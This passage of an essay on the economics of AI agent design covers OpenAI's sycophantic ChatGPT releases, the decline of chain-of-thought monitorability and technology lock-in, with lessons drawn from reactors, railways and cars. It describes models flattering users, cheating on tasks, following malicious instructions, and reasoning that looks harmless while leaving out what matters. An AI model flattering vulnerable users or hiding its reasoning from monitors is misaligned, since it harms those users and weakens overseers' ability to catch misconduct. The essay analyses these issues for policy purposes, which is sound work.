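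Milder flattery lasted much longer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive said the restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back any further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. This was a version of the correlated-traits problem, since the improvements that customers wanted came with a fault. OpenAI didn't release a markedly less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August.

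By November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. We can't tell from these cases how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, but even if it regularly did, a company would probably miss the problem in user trials. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and their approval would raise the model's score.

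The market continued to reward warmth after OpenAI had reduced it. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting customers choose a friendlier personality.

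OpenAI has promised to block releases over problems like sycophancy even when user trials look good. That gives its staff a way to resist commercial pressure, but customers still prefer agreeable answers, and other developers face the same pressure. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study that found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

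### Who benefits from readable reasoning

In the simulated token market, the agents also stopped writing out their reasoning. AI companies pay for every token their models generate, so cost pressure could in principle remove readable reasoning from commercial products too.

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces its next token, so it solves hard problems by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to working on a scratchpad. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why this helps safety. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, any sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through the written text, which people can usually understand. Models that cheat on a task or follow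 a malicious instruction have often said so plainly in their reasoning, and a second model can watch for such statements and flag an action for review. OpenAI found that monitors that read the reasoning do far better than those that see only actions and answers, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor.

Readable reasoning is only a partial safeguard. A model's reasoning can look harmless because the model left out what matters, or because the harmful action needed little thought.

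Readable reasoning also has commercial value where people check the work. In the earlier example of an eight-hour task, each attempt used about $29 of computing, and the person checking it cost $120 an hour. Suppose a design without readable reasoning reduced the computing cost by 30%, or $8.70. A buyer who checks the work would still prefer the readable design if it saved the checker more than about four and a half minutes per attempt, but a buyer who doesn't check would take the cheaper design.

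Many buyers never see a model's full reasoning, partly because rivals could use it to train their own models. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users only a summary and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. The developer's staff and monitors can still read the full reasoning, but customers who can't read it have less reason to pay for it, so whether it is kept depends more on the developer.

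Korbak and colleagues warn that if users could see a model's reasoning, developers might train the reasoning to look harmless to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment, and it would then reveal less about what the model was doing. They therefore make no recommendation about showing it to users.

Developers have their own reasons to keep models' reasoning readable. Readable reasoning helps them find faulty tests and notice when a model has found a way to cheat in training. It also helps them catch agents that misbehave, but much of that benefit goes to outsiders, as it would have in the Medicare breach.

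### Cheaper reasoning without words

Pressure to cut costs can make a model's reasoning less readable in two ways. A developer can reward the model for reasoning more briefly, which may lead it to leave out important steps, according to Korbak and colleagues. A developer can also change the architecture so that the model does less of its reasoning in words.

In the designs that *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes, the model feeds its internal state, a long list of numbers, back into itself without first converting it to a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information, while a list of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold up to 64,000. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that such models can compress written reasoning into much more compact states and explore several lines of thought at once. Skipping the conversion to tokens makes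 the reasoning efficient but also unreadable to people, so the two traits are hard to separate.

This became a commercial issue in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that part of the model uses "recurrent depth", which means running its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. This can reduce the computing needed for each prompt at a time when many businesses are complaining about the cost of the best models, but it leaves some of the reasoning unwritten. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation, in which the company acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

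OpenAI says that this finding comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. Both results can be true. Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. Astra may commit fewer everyday violations while OpenAI has less chance of catching a rare, serious one. Customers are more likely to notice the drop in everyday violations than the difficulty of monitoring.

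Whether cost was the main cause is less clear. TNW (2026) cites reports that OpenAI reduced visibility into the model to improve its capabilities, which the company hasn't confirmed. OpenAI's own research also points to capability. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which OpenAI published in November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models better at predicting text can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Some architectural changes had the same effect. Their measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. If they are right, readable reasoning would decline even if tokens were free, because customers pay for intelligence.

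Testing outside the companies shows a similar trend. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the models the institute tests before release.

Developers may be able to weaken the link. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training objective that made models' reasoning more informative to a monitor, including in models whose monitorability had already declined. It is unknown whether the gains would survive further training. Developers would also have to be willing to spend computing and staff time on a property that few customers ask for.

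### What developers have promised

The main commitments so far protect the reasoning that models still write. In its January 2026 *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advised developers to publish tests of monitorability and, "all else equal", not to train reasoning to look nice. In March, Korbak, Carroll and Baker restated OpenAI's commitment not to apply training pressure directly to its models' reasoning. They added that OpenAI would report how well its models can control what they write in that reasoning.

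A developer can keep these promises and still adopt an architecture in which less of the model's reasoning is written out. Korbak and colleagues had gone further in 2025, suggesting that developers consider whether to proceed with an architecture whose reasoning people can't monitor, and explain their decision if they release it. One co-author was OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said during the Astra dispute that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". In such a race, a company that kept its models' reasoning readable would bear the extra cost alone, while everyone would benefit if a dangerous model were caught.

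Disclosure could change that incentive. Redwood Research has proposed that companies reveal how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow, and has defined a measure of this based on the longest chain of computation a model can complete without writing anything readable. Customers and insurers could then compare models on this property, and some might pay for one whose reasoning is more readable.

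Unreadable reasoning could also reduce what a company pays for the harm it causes. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. If the lack of a readable record halved the share of losses that outsiders could trace to an agent, λ in the earlier example would fall from 0.15 to 0.075, and the developer would save on damages as well as on computing. The EU's new product-liability rules would only partly offset this.

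## How one design becomes dominant and hard to displace

Liability rules can also come too late, after an industry has built itself around a design. If new rules raise λ from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first refund example, the drafting system is worth $33,000 a month and the autonomous one $24,000, so the retailer goes back to using clerks. But by then, years of widespread use may have made autonomous systems worth an extra $27,000 a month, because other companies' software connects to them and vendors have fixed many of their faults. The autonomous system would then be worth $51,000, and the retailer would keep it. It would switch only if λ rose above 0.8, although the drafting system would still be better if the retailer paid for all the harm ($25,000 against $7,000).

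Economists say a technology has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Strong increasing returns can cause lock-in, where a design stays in use because switching is costly, even if another would work better.

### How an industry settles on a standard

The business scholars William Abernathy and James Utterback described in 1978 how new kinds of product lose their early variety. Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* divides the process into three phases. In the fluid phase, makers sell many forms of the product, often crude and expensive, and nobody is sure which qualities will matter. In the transitional phase, a dominant design, the form most makers and buyers settle on, begins to emerge. In the specific phase, makers compete mainly on price. By then they have fitted their equipment so closely to the product that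 even a minor change can force several others.

In 1990, Anderson and Tushman tested a version of this account on the histories of cement (1888–1980), glass (1893–1980) and minicomputers (1958–1982). They counted a design as dominant if it held more than half of new sales for at least four years. Where patents were not a significant factor, a technical breakthrough generally led to a period of competing designs and then to a single standard. The breakthrough never became the standard, which lagged behind the best technology in the industry.

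A dominant design therefore need not be the most advanced one. It may still have been the right choice for most customers, who also care about price and reliability. If AI follows the same pattern, the standard agent will do less on its own than the most autonomous systems available. That would fit Pan and colleagues' 2025 finding that deployed agents took far fewer steps than research prototypes. But three industries are a small sample, and a less capable design may also have weaker safeguards.

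In the industries Anderson and Tushman studied, most technical progress came while rival designs were still competing. Abernathy and Utterback, in an extract in MIT Technology Review's *The Evolution of Innovation* (2010), attribute more than half of the eventual economic gain from products such as light bulbs and steel to the many small improvements that follow a major innovation. The two findings are compatible because one concerns technical progress and the other economic gain. Together they suggest that an unusual design, such as Bengio's disinterested Predictor, has its best chance before a standard forms, since most of the money afterwards goes into making the standard cheaper.

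No AI agent could pass the four-year test yet, because companies have sold agents built on language models in large numbers only since about 2025. Anderson and Tushman thought people can recognise a dominant design only in retrospect, but Utterback cites George White, who thought some signs were visible early. In White's account, a future dominant design removes a technical constraint without imposing a severe new one, makes other improvements more valuable, opens new markets and builds on existing operations. Agents fit this description fairly well. A refund agent, for example, can use the retailer's existing payment software, and it improves whenever the underlying model does. However, someone still has to check the agent's work, which may be a severe new constraint.

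When a design became dominant also depends on how closely one looks. Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, point out that one historian of cars can date the dominant engine to 1902, when internal combustion won, and also to the 1930s, when the V-8 did. Similarly, the AI industry could settle on models that call tools in a loop long before it settles how much they may do without approval.

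Murmann and Frenken argue that the parts of a product that affect many of its functions are the hardest to change. At first, a human approval step affects few other parts, and a vendor can add one by changing a setting. Once a retailer has dismissed its clerks and promised customers instant refunds, it has to change much of its business to restore that step.

### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how chance can decide which design wins. In the model that Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, made famous, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Buyers of type R naturally prefer A, and buyers of type S prefer B. Both types are equally common, and they arrive in random order. If n_A and n_B buyers have already chosen each technology, the next one compares these values:

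| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R buyer | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S buyer | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

An R buyer chooses B instead of A once B's lead, n_B − n_A, exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r. An S buyer chooses A instead of B once A's lead, n_A − n_B, exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s. Once either lead passes its threshold, every new buyer chooses the leading technology, so its lead can only grow.

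Let A be agents and B be tools, with these invented starting values:

| | Agent | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| R, a firm that wants speed | 10 | 9 |
| S, a firm that wants control | 7 | 10 |

If every earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's value, R firms give up agents when tools lead by 2, and S firms give up tools when agents lead by 4. The same eight firms can produce opposite outcomes:

| Order of arrival | Agents' lead after each firm | What later firms buy |
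|---|---|---|
| R S R R R S R R | 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4 | Agents |
| S S R R R R R R | −1, −2, −3, −4, −5, −6, −7, −8 | Tools |

In the second row, the first two firms happened to want control. The third wanted speed, but by then a tool was worth 11 to it and an agent only 10.

Agents take the whole market if their lead reaches 4 before it falls to −2. The chance of this is the distance to the tools' threshold divided by the distance between the two thresholds, which is 2/6, or one third. On average, the outcome is settled after eight firms have chosen. Tools are the better standard, because their starting value averages 9.5 across the two types of firm, compared with 8.5 for agents. Agents can still win even though each firm picks what is best for it at the time.

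The mix of buyers also affects which design becomes dominant. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical appendix, extends the model to markets where one type of buyer is more common. If 60% of arriving firms want speed, agents win about 61% of the time, even though tools would still be worth 0.6 more to the average firm.

A small policy can help early but be useless once one design has a large lead. A charge of 0.5 on each agent from the start would cut agents' chance of winning from a third to a fifth. Once agents lead by 24, the same charge changes nothing, because even firms that want control prefer agents by 21.

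The model assumes that buyers can't wait, never replace what they bought and don't try to predict what others will do. It also assumes that vendors can't cut prices to gain an early lead. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) considers several variations, one of which is important for AI. If the benefits of adoption eventually level off, both technologies can survive. In the example, if adoption could never add more than 2 to a technology's value, firms that want control would always choose tools over agents.

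### Whether markets really get stuck

The usual example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the QWERTY layout in the 1870s to stop an early machine's typebars from jamming. Typists learned it, so employers bought machines that used it, and schools taught it. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) argued that the industry had standardised too early on the wrong layout. He blamed three conditions: typists' skills and machines had to match, typing on a common layout became cheaper as it spread, and typists could not easily unlearn what they knew. Later keyboards didn't jam, and August Dvorak designed a rival layout in 1932, but QWERTY remained the standard.

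David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found the Navy study badly designed and reported that Dvorak, then a naval officer, seemed to have been involved in it. In a 1956 government study, typists needed more than 25 days of four-hour sessions on the Dvorak keyboard just to regain their old speed. Ergonomic research suggested that Dvorak's layout was only a few per cent faster than QWERTY.

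Whether QWERTY was an error depends on the size of that advantage. A typist who types for 1,000 hours a year and needs 100 hours of retraining would recover those hours in about five months if the new layout were 35% faster, a figure Arthur mentions. If it were 3% faster, recovery would take nearly three and a half years, and staying with QWERTY would be sensible. Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about keyboards, but they do not refute Arthur's model, which shows that a worse technology can win without showing that it often does.

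Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) makes a related distinction. Few people would dispute that the past influences the future, which is the mild form of path dependence. The controversial claim is that markets stay locked into choices that no longer make sense. Liebowitz and Margolis had separated three degrees of path dependence in 1995:

- First-degree path dependence does no harm. A country that drives on the left could equally well have settled on the right.
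- Second-degree path dependence leads to regret, but people chose reasonably given what they knew.
- Third-degree path dependence is a remediable error. People could have recognised a better outcome and reached it at an acceptable cost, but did not.

Only third-degree path dependence is a failure that someone could have corrected, and Liebowitz and Margolis thought convincing examples of it were scarce. The owner of a better design can profit by renting it cheaply, training users or paying early adopters to switch.

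That argument is much weaker when outsiders bear the harm. If the retailer pays for none of the harm, the uncapped refund agent earns it $7,000 a month more than the capped one, while adding $90,000 a month in expected losses for others. Even if everyone involved knows this, a vendor of capped agents can't make money by correcting it. A remediable error about safety can therefore arise without increasing returns, though they affect how hard the error is to undo.

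Society may also discover only after a decade of rare disasters that supervised systems would have been better, which would be second-degree path dependence. David, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied to critics who took his theory as a case for governments to pick winners. He thought governments could do more good by keeping the market from settling on one design before people had learned enough about the alternatives. This advice suits AI agents well because a buyer's trial reveals little about rare failures.

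### What makes agents more attractive as they spread

Usage data is the most discussed source of increasing returns in AI. A vendor with more customers sees more of its product's mistakes and can train on them. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026), a theoretical paper, models when this lets a leader widen its lead. If rivals close 40% of the gap in each period, the gap shrinks by 10% when the leader's extra data reopens 30% of it and grows by 10% when the data reopens 50%. The paper predicts that data will help most in work such as coding, where mistakes are visible and recoverable, and least where failures stay hidden or are catastrophic. More use would therefore help an agent avoid everyday errors much sooner than disasters.

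There is some direct evidence that usage data improves AI products. The coding company Cursor reported in September 2025 that it had trained its autocomplete model on whether users accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. But autocomplete is a tool, so usage data can entrench tools as well as agents. Business contracts limit the effect, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default. Training on users' ratings can also make a model worse, as it did with the flattering version of ChatGPT.

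Shared protocols favour agents more clearly. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 as a standard way to connect models to other software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. Connecting 5 models to 1,000 programs takes 5,000 connectors without a standard but only about 1,005 pieces of work with one, and each new program becomes available to every model. By December 2025, when Anthropic handed the protocol to a foundation, it counted more than 10,000 public servers offering such connections. A drafting system can use these connections to look up an order, for example, but a system that can also act benefits more from them.

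Developers are also investing in training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts long tasks and software scores the result. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. A developer can reuse an environment for its next model, so each one lowers the cost of improving agents later. The same environment may do little for designs that rely on human supervision, because a model that practises alone learns to finish the task but not when to ask for help. Developers could avoid this bias by adding simulated supervisors.

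In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware. Today's AI chips suit the large matrix calculations in Transformers, which makes a radically different kind of model expensive to try. But the retailer's drafting system and its autonomous rival can run on the same model and chips, so this lock-in does not favour agents over tools. It also does not protect readable reasoning, because recurrent depth needs the same kinds of calculation.

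Within a firm, staff habits may be the strongest force keeping a design in place. Anthropic's most experienced coding users let the agent run without manual approval about twice as often as newcomers did. People can also lose the skills they would need to go back. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop. The AI was only a tool, so people can come to depend even on systems that never act on their own.

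Rehiring adds to the cost of switching. If finding and training ten clerks costs the retailer $60,000, and new liability rules make the drafting system worth $9,000 a month more than its current one, the retailer needs almost seven months to recover its money. It might not switch if it expects the rules to change.

### What keeps switching cheap

In Arthur's model, buyers choose once and keep what they bought, but AI customers usually pay by the month or by the token. Developers replace their AI models within months, and each release gives customers a reason to compare their options again. Many providers accept requests in the same format, so a simple application can be switched to another provider's model by changing a few lines of code.

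Even so, companies change suppliers less often than this suggests. The *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* from the venture firm Menlo Ventures reported that 11% of the businesses surveyed had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Yet Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25%. It seems a leader can lose its position quickly, partly because new spending goes elsewhere. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which overtook OpenAI in these figures.

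Agents are harder to move to a different AI model than chatbots are. In 2025, executives told the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz that switching models was getting harder as they built agents. One said their company had tuned pages of instructions for OpenAI's models, and that retesting an agent after a change took a lot of engineering time.

Rapid replacement also erodes a design's accumulated advantages. Suppose each year of widespread use makes autonomous systems worth another $9,000 a month. If nothing became obsolete, the advantage would reach $45,000 a month after five years. Even a λ of 1, which counts all the harm, would then no longer favour the clerks, but only because the drafting system had never had the same chance to improve. If new technology made half of the accumulated advantage obsolete each year, the advantage would never exceed $18,000 a month, and a λ above 0.7 would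 still favour the clerks.

### One supplier or one form

A shared protocol can weaken lock-in to a supplier while strengthening lock-in to agents as a design. It lets a retailer replace one vendor's agent with another's, but it also makes every agent more useful, which strengthens the position of agents in general. Competition authorities could therefore keep five vendors in the market while all five sell much the same design.

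How firmly agents as a form become locked in depends on how much of their progress tools share. In Arthur's model, let each adopter of one technology also add a fraction c of the usual benefit to the other. A lead is then worth only 1 − c as much per adopter, and the thresholds move apart:

| Share of the benefit that spills over, c | Leads that lock in tools and agents | Average number of firms before lock-in |
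|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3 and 7 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 11 and 31 | 341 |

Tools and agents share chips, general models and many software connections, so c may be high. If c is 0.9, the technology might change completely before either form became dominant. But tools gain less than agents do from environments that train models to work unsupervised, and they gain nothing when a retailer dismisses its clerks. Lock-in is therefore most likely to be local, with particular firms and trades losing the people who could supervise while the technology for supervised designs remains available.

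A market locked into agents could still switch to a different kind of agent. In the refund example, a capped agent can use the same connections and trained staff as an uncapped one, so it gains the same $27,000 a month from widespread adoption. At a λ of 0.6, the capped agent comes to $98,000, the uncapped one to $51,000 and the drafting system to $33,000. Liability rules that came too late to bring back the clerks would therefore still be early enough to make firms cap their agents.

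Standards can also gain safeguards after people start using them, most easily while the standards are new. The first version of the Model Context Protocol had no standard way to check what a connected agent was allowed to do. A revision in March 2025, four months after the release, added one.

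## What past technologies show about safety and market choice

AI agents are too new for anyone to know which designs will last or how much harm they will do over decades. Nuclear reactors, railway cars, motor cars and airliners have much longer records. Each came in competing designs, some safer than others, but the danger fell on different people in each industry.

### Nuclear reactors

A conventional reactor needs a moderator, which slows neutrons so that the chain reaction continues, and a coolant, which carries away heat. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Their main rivals in the 1950s were gas-cooled reactors, which used graphite as the moderator, and heavy-water reactors, whose water contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Ordinary water absorbs more neutrons than graphite or heavy water, so light-water reactors need enriched uranium. The United States could already enrich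 uranium for weapons, while Britain, France and Canada began with designs that could run on natural uranium. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate.

Light-water reactors came to dominate the market instead. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes this largely to the US Navy, which adopted and developed the design early because it wanted a compact engine for submarines. The Navy launched the *Nautilus*, with a light-water reactor, in 1954, and the same programme produced America's first full-scale civilian plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. The US government then promoted the design in Europe. From 1963 General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, but the orders gave light water a long lead in experience.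 Cowan presents the outcome as a case of lock-in to a technology that many considered inferior.

There are physical reasons to think some of the alternatives to light-water reactors were safer. A light-water core is small and produces a lot of heat, so it can start to melt within hours if cooling stops. A core with a large mass of graphite heats up much more slowly, which gives operators more time. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that the industry's accumulated experience with light water kept engineers from developing safer reactors, even after severe accidents.

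The alternatives to light-water reactors also had problems. Graphite can burn, and a fire at Britain's Windscale plant in 1957 released radioactive material. Britain ordered an advanced gas-cooled reactor, Dungeness B, in 1965 and did not get electricity from it until 1983. Fort St. Vrain, a helium-cooled plant in Colorado, was so unreliable that its owner closed it after ten years. In the Canadian heavy-water design, power tends to rise if the coolant boils, so the plant needs fast shutdown systems. No alternative received as much development as light water, so we can't tell whether these weaknesses were permanent or whether more experience would have removed them.

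Utilities could not have determined which reactor design was safer from accident records, just as the retailer can learn little about rare disasters from a trial. After 100 reactor-years, a design with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a severe accident would still have a 90% chance of having had none, compared with 99% for a design ten times as safe.

The law also limited what an accident could cost the industry. A US government study in 1957 put property damage from a worst-case accident at up to $7 billion. The Price-Anderson Act of the same year capped liability at $560 million. Private insurance covered $60 million of that, less than 1% of the worst-case damage, and the government covered the rest. The owner would still lose the plant, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979, when a partial meltdown led to a clean-up that cost about $1 billion. American utilities had already begun cancelling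 reactors because of rising costs, and after the accident they stopped ordering new ones for almost three decades rather than switching to a safer kind.

The choice of reactor design may also not have been a market choice at all. Nuclear Engineering International says that governments led the development of reactors and that non-technical factors largely drove the choice. *Political Designs* explains two French reactors through the country's postwar politics, and the French government gave up gas-graphite reactors for light water in 1969. American utilities chose freely among the plants on offer, but the Navy and government subsidies had already influenced which plants were offered. The case is better evidence that an early customer can set an industry's direction than that ordinary buyers prefer more dangerous designs.

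### Couplers and brakes on American railways

Private companies made most of the decisions on American railways. In the 1880s a trainman joined two freight cars by standing between them and dropping a pin through a metal link as they came together. To stop the train, brakemen walked along the roofs of moving cars and turned a brake wheel on each one. Safer equipment already existed. George Westinghouse's air brake let the engineer stop the whole train from the locomotive, and in 1873 Eli Janney had patented a coupler that closed by itself when two cars met.

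Railway work remained dangerous. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) reports that in 1893 one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died. Makers of artificial limbs advertised to railway workers, and a brakeman's missing fingers were a sign of experience.

The railways adopted automatic air brakes and new couplers much sooner on passenger cars than on freight cars. In 1889 more than 90% of passenger cars had automatic air brakes, but fewer than 8% of freight cars did (Usselman 1984, *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*). The Pennsylvania Railroad adopted Janney's coupler for its passenger cars in 1876 but kept the link and pin on its 13,697 freight cars (*The Strongest Handshake In The World*, Invention & Technology).

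One explanation is that a railway lost fares if it frightened its passengers, who were its customers, but paid very little when a worker died. Courts usually denied a claim if the worker had accepted the risk, had been partly at fault or had been injured through a colleague's mistake. In *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, Aldrich cites surveys from about 1900 in which only half the families of workers killed in accidents received anything, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. He estimates that a worker's death cost a railway perhaps $200.

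At about $200 per death, the 310 coupling deaths of 1893 cost the industry about $62,000. Opponents of legislation said safety equipment would cost $25–30 million. At 5% interest, $25 million would cost $1.25 million a year, about 20 times as much as the deaths. The railways also paid something for injuries, but that year's 8,753 coupling injuries would have had to cost an average of about $136 each to make up the difference.

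Usselman emphasises another explanation. Railways constantly exchanged freight cars but usually kept their passenger cars. An automatic coupler works only if the next car has a compatible one. If a tenth of cars have compatible couplers and trains are assembled at random, only 1% of couplings join two equipped cars. Even at 68%, the share equipped by mid-1898, fewer than half do. Each company therefore had reason to wait for the others. There were also more than 4,000 coupler patents by 1887, so a company that moved early risked choosing a type that nobody else used.

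The exceptions support both explanations. Some western railways, which could coordinate more easily and had mountains to cross, fitted air brakes to freight cars early. The Pennsylvania Railroad bought them for cars that carried livestock, a valuable cargo, while brakemen still climbed over its other freight cars to set the brakes by hand.

By the late 1880s the industry had begun to solve the coordination problem on its own. An association of car builders made Janney's type of coupler its standard in 1887, and the patent's owners waived part of their rights in 1888. Aldrich says that railways then began to install the new equipment, partly because it raised productivity. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required automatic couplers and power brakes on interstate trains by 1898, and extensions moved the deadline to August 1900. The Act also provided that workers did not accept the risk of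 illegal equipment by staying in their jobs, which removed one of the railways' main defences in court.

These rates for coupling accidents come from McDonald's figures:

| Year | Deaths per 1,000 trainmen | Injuries per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1899 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
| 1901 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1908 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

The drop between 1893 and 1894 came too early for the law to explain much of it. An economic depression had begun, and the railways were moving less freight. The strongest evidence that the law reduced injuries is the 60% fall in the injury rate between 1899 and 1901, when the railways had to equip their remaining cars.

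The law made coupling and braking safer, but not trainmen's work as a whole. According to Aldrich's figures, deaths from those two tasks fell from 3.64 to 2.81 per 1,000 trainmen between 1895 and 1901, while deaths from all other causes rose from 2.81 to 4.54. The rise was probably due in part to busier traffic after the depression.

Later laws made work accidents in general more expensive for employers. A federal law of 1908 raised the cost of a railway worker's death to about $2,000, and 44 states introduced workers' compensation between 1911 and 1921. Aldrich credits these changes with starting the long decline in work accidents. In the steel industry, the injury rate fell by nearly three-quarters between 1910–13 and 1937–39. The laws had little effect on small companies because, as in the refund example, they paid essentially the same insurance premium whatever their accident rate.

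### Whether safety sold cars

Car buyers, unlike railway companies, are among the people most at risk from what they buy. In September 1955 Ford introduced its 1956 models with stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to give way in a crash. Buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard. Ford spent a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget promoting safety. Chevrolet, its main rival at General Motors (GM), had restyled its cars and advertised their power.

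Chevrolet outsold Ford, and in early 1956 Ford went back to advertising style and performance. The Henry Ford museum says that selling safety had not increased car sales and that many in the industry concluded "Safety doesn't sell."

*Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation, disputes that conclusion. Ford's sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the industry's fell by 26.6%. Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%, while GM's stayed at 50.8%. Between 11% and 14% of Ford buyers ordered belts, and demand rose so quickly that Ford needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making 50 a month. The padding went into 45% of cars. By comparison, 25% of buyers had ordered Ford's automatic transmission in its first year, though a transmission cost many times as much as the $16 padding.

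Ronan also reports allegations that GM executives pressed Ford to end the campaign because talk of crashes would hurt all car sales. That account comes largely from Ralph Nader, a leading critic of GM, so it is weaker evidence than the sales figures.

Those figures show that the campaign didn't ruin Ford's sales, but not that it won many customers from Chevrolet. In a Ford survey, 14% of buyers gave safety as their main reason for choosing the car. Ford could profitably sell belts to those buyers without making safety the theme of every advertisement. Both sides may be partly right, since safety sold as an option to a minority but had little effect on which company led the market.

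Many buyers also thought it was safer to be thrown clear of a crash, although researchers at Cornell University had found that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Others feared that a seat belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car, but the Cornell data showed fires in 0.2% of injury accidents and submersion in 0.3%. Buyers who did want belts couldn't tell good ones from bad by looking, and when Consumers Union tested 39 brands in 1956, 26 failed. Buyers bore the harm from crashes and could see that crashes happened, but they couldn't see how much the car's design affected that harm.

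Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, and the federal standards that took effect in 1968 soon made seat belts standard equipment. But in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore them. Use rose after states began to require it. Like an unfastened seat belt, an approval step offers little protection if a clerk clicks through it without reading.

Regulators began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s, and the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) started its own ratings in 1995. Evidence on whether buyers respond is mixed. In *Crash Test Dummies*, Pruitt and Hoffer (2004) found that televised IIHS tests affected neither market shares nor share prices. They suggest this may be partly because of how the programme presented the tests, and partly because buyers already had a rough idea of how safe cars were.

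Cicchino (2013), in *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, surveyed 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealers after a new crash test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Sales of the well-rated Subaru Forester had risen by 14%, and sales of the poorly rated Jeep Patriot had fallen by 2%. But Subaru had just redesigned the Forester, so the rating may explain only part of the increase. The institute also has an interest in showing that its ratings matter. Buyers had easier access to safety information by then because new-car window stickers had to show the government's star ratings, a requirement that AAA's *Safety Ratings* dates to 2006.

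A safety rating can change designs even if few buyers use it. Suppose a maker sells 200,000 cars a year at a profit of $2,000 each, and a poor rating would reduce its sales by 2%. It would lose $8 million a year, so it would gain by spending anything less than $40 per car to earn a better rating. A researcher would find it hard to detect a 2% change in sales. Newly designed cars began to do better in IIHS tests after 1995, having shown no such trend before.

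Cars.com's *Crash Tests Work* describes a study of 20 years of fatal crashes in which models with one government star had an 18% higher death rate than the same models after they had earned five. Two-star versions had a 36% higher rate, worse than one-star versions, which suggests that stars don't measure safety precisely. Other improvements over those years may explain part of these differences. The general link between better ratings and fewer deaths is credible because Pruitt and Hoffer also found that injury claims closely followed crash ratings among similar vehicles.

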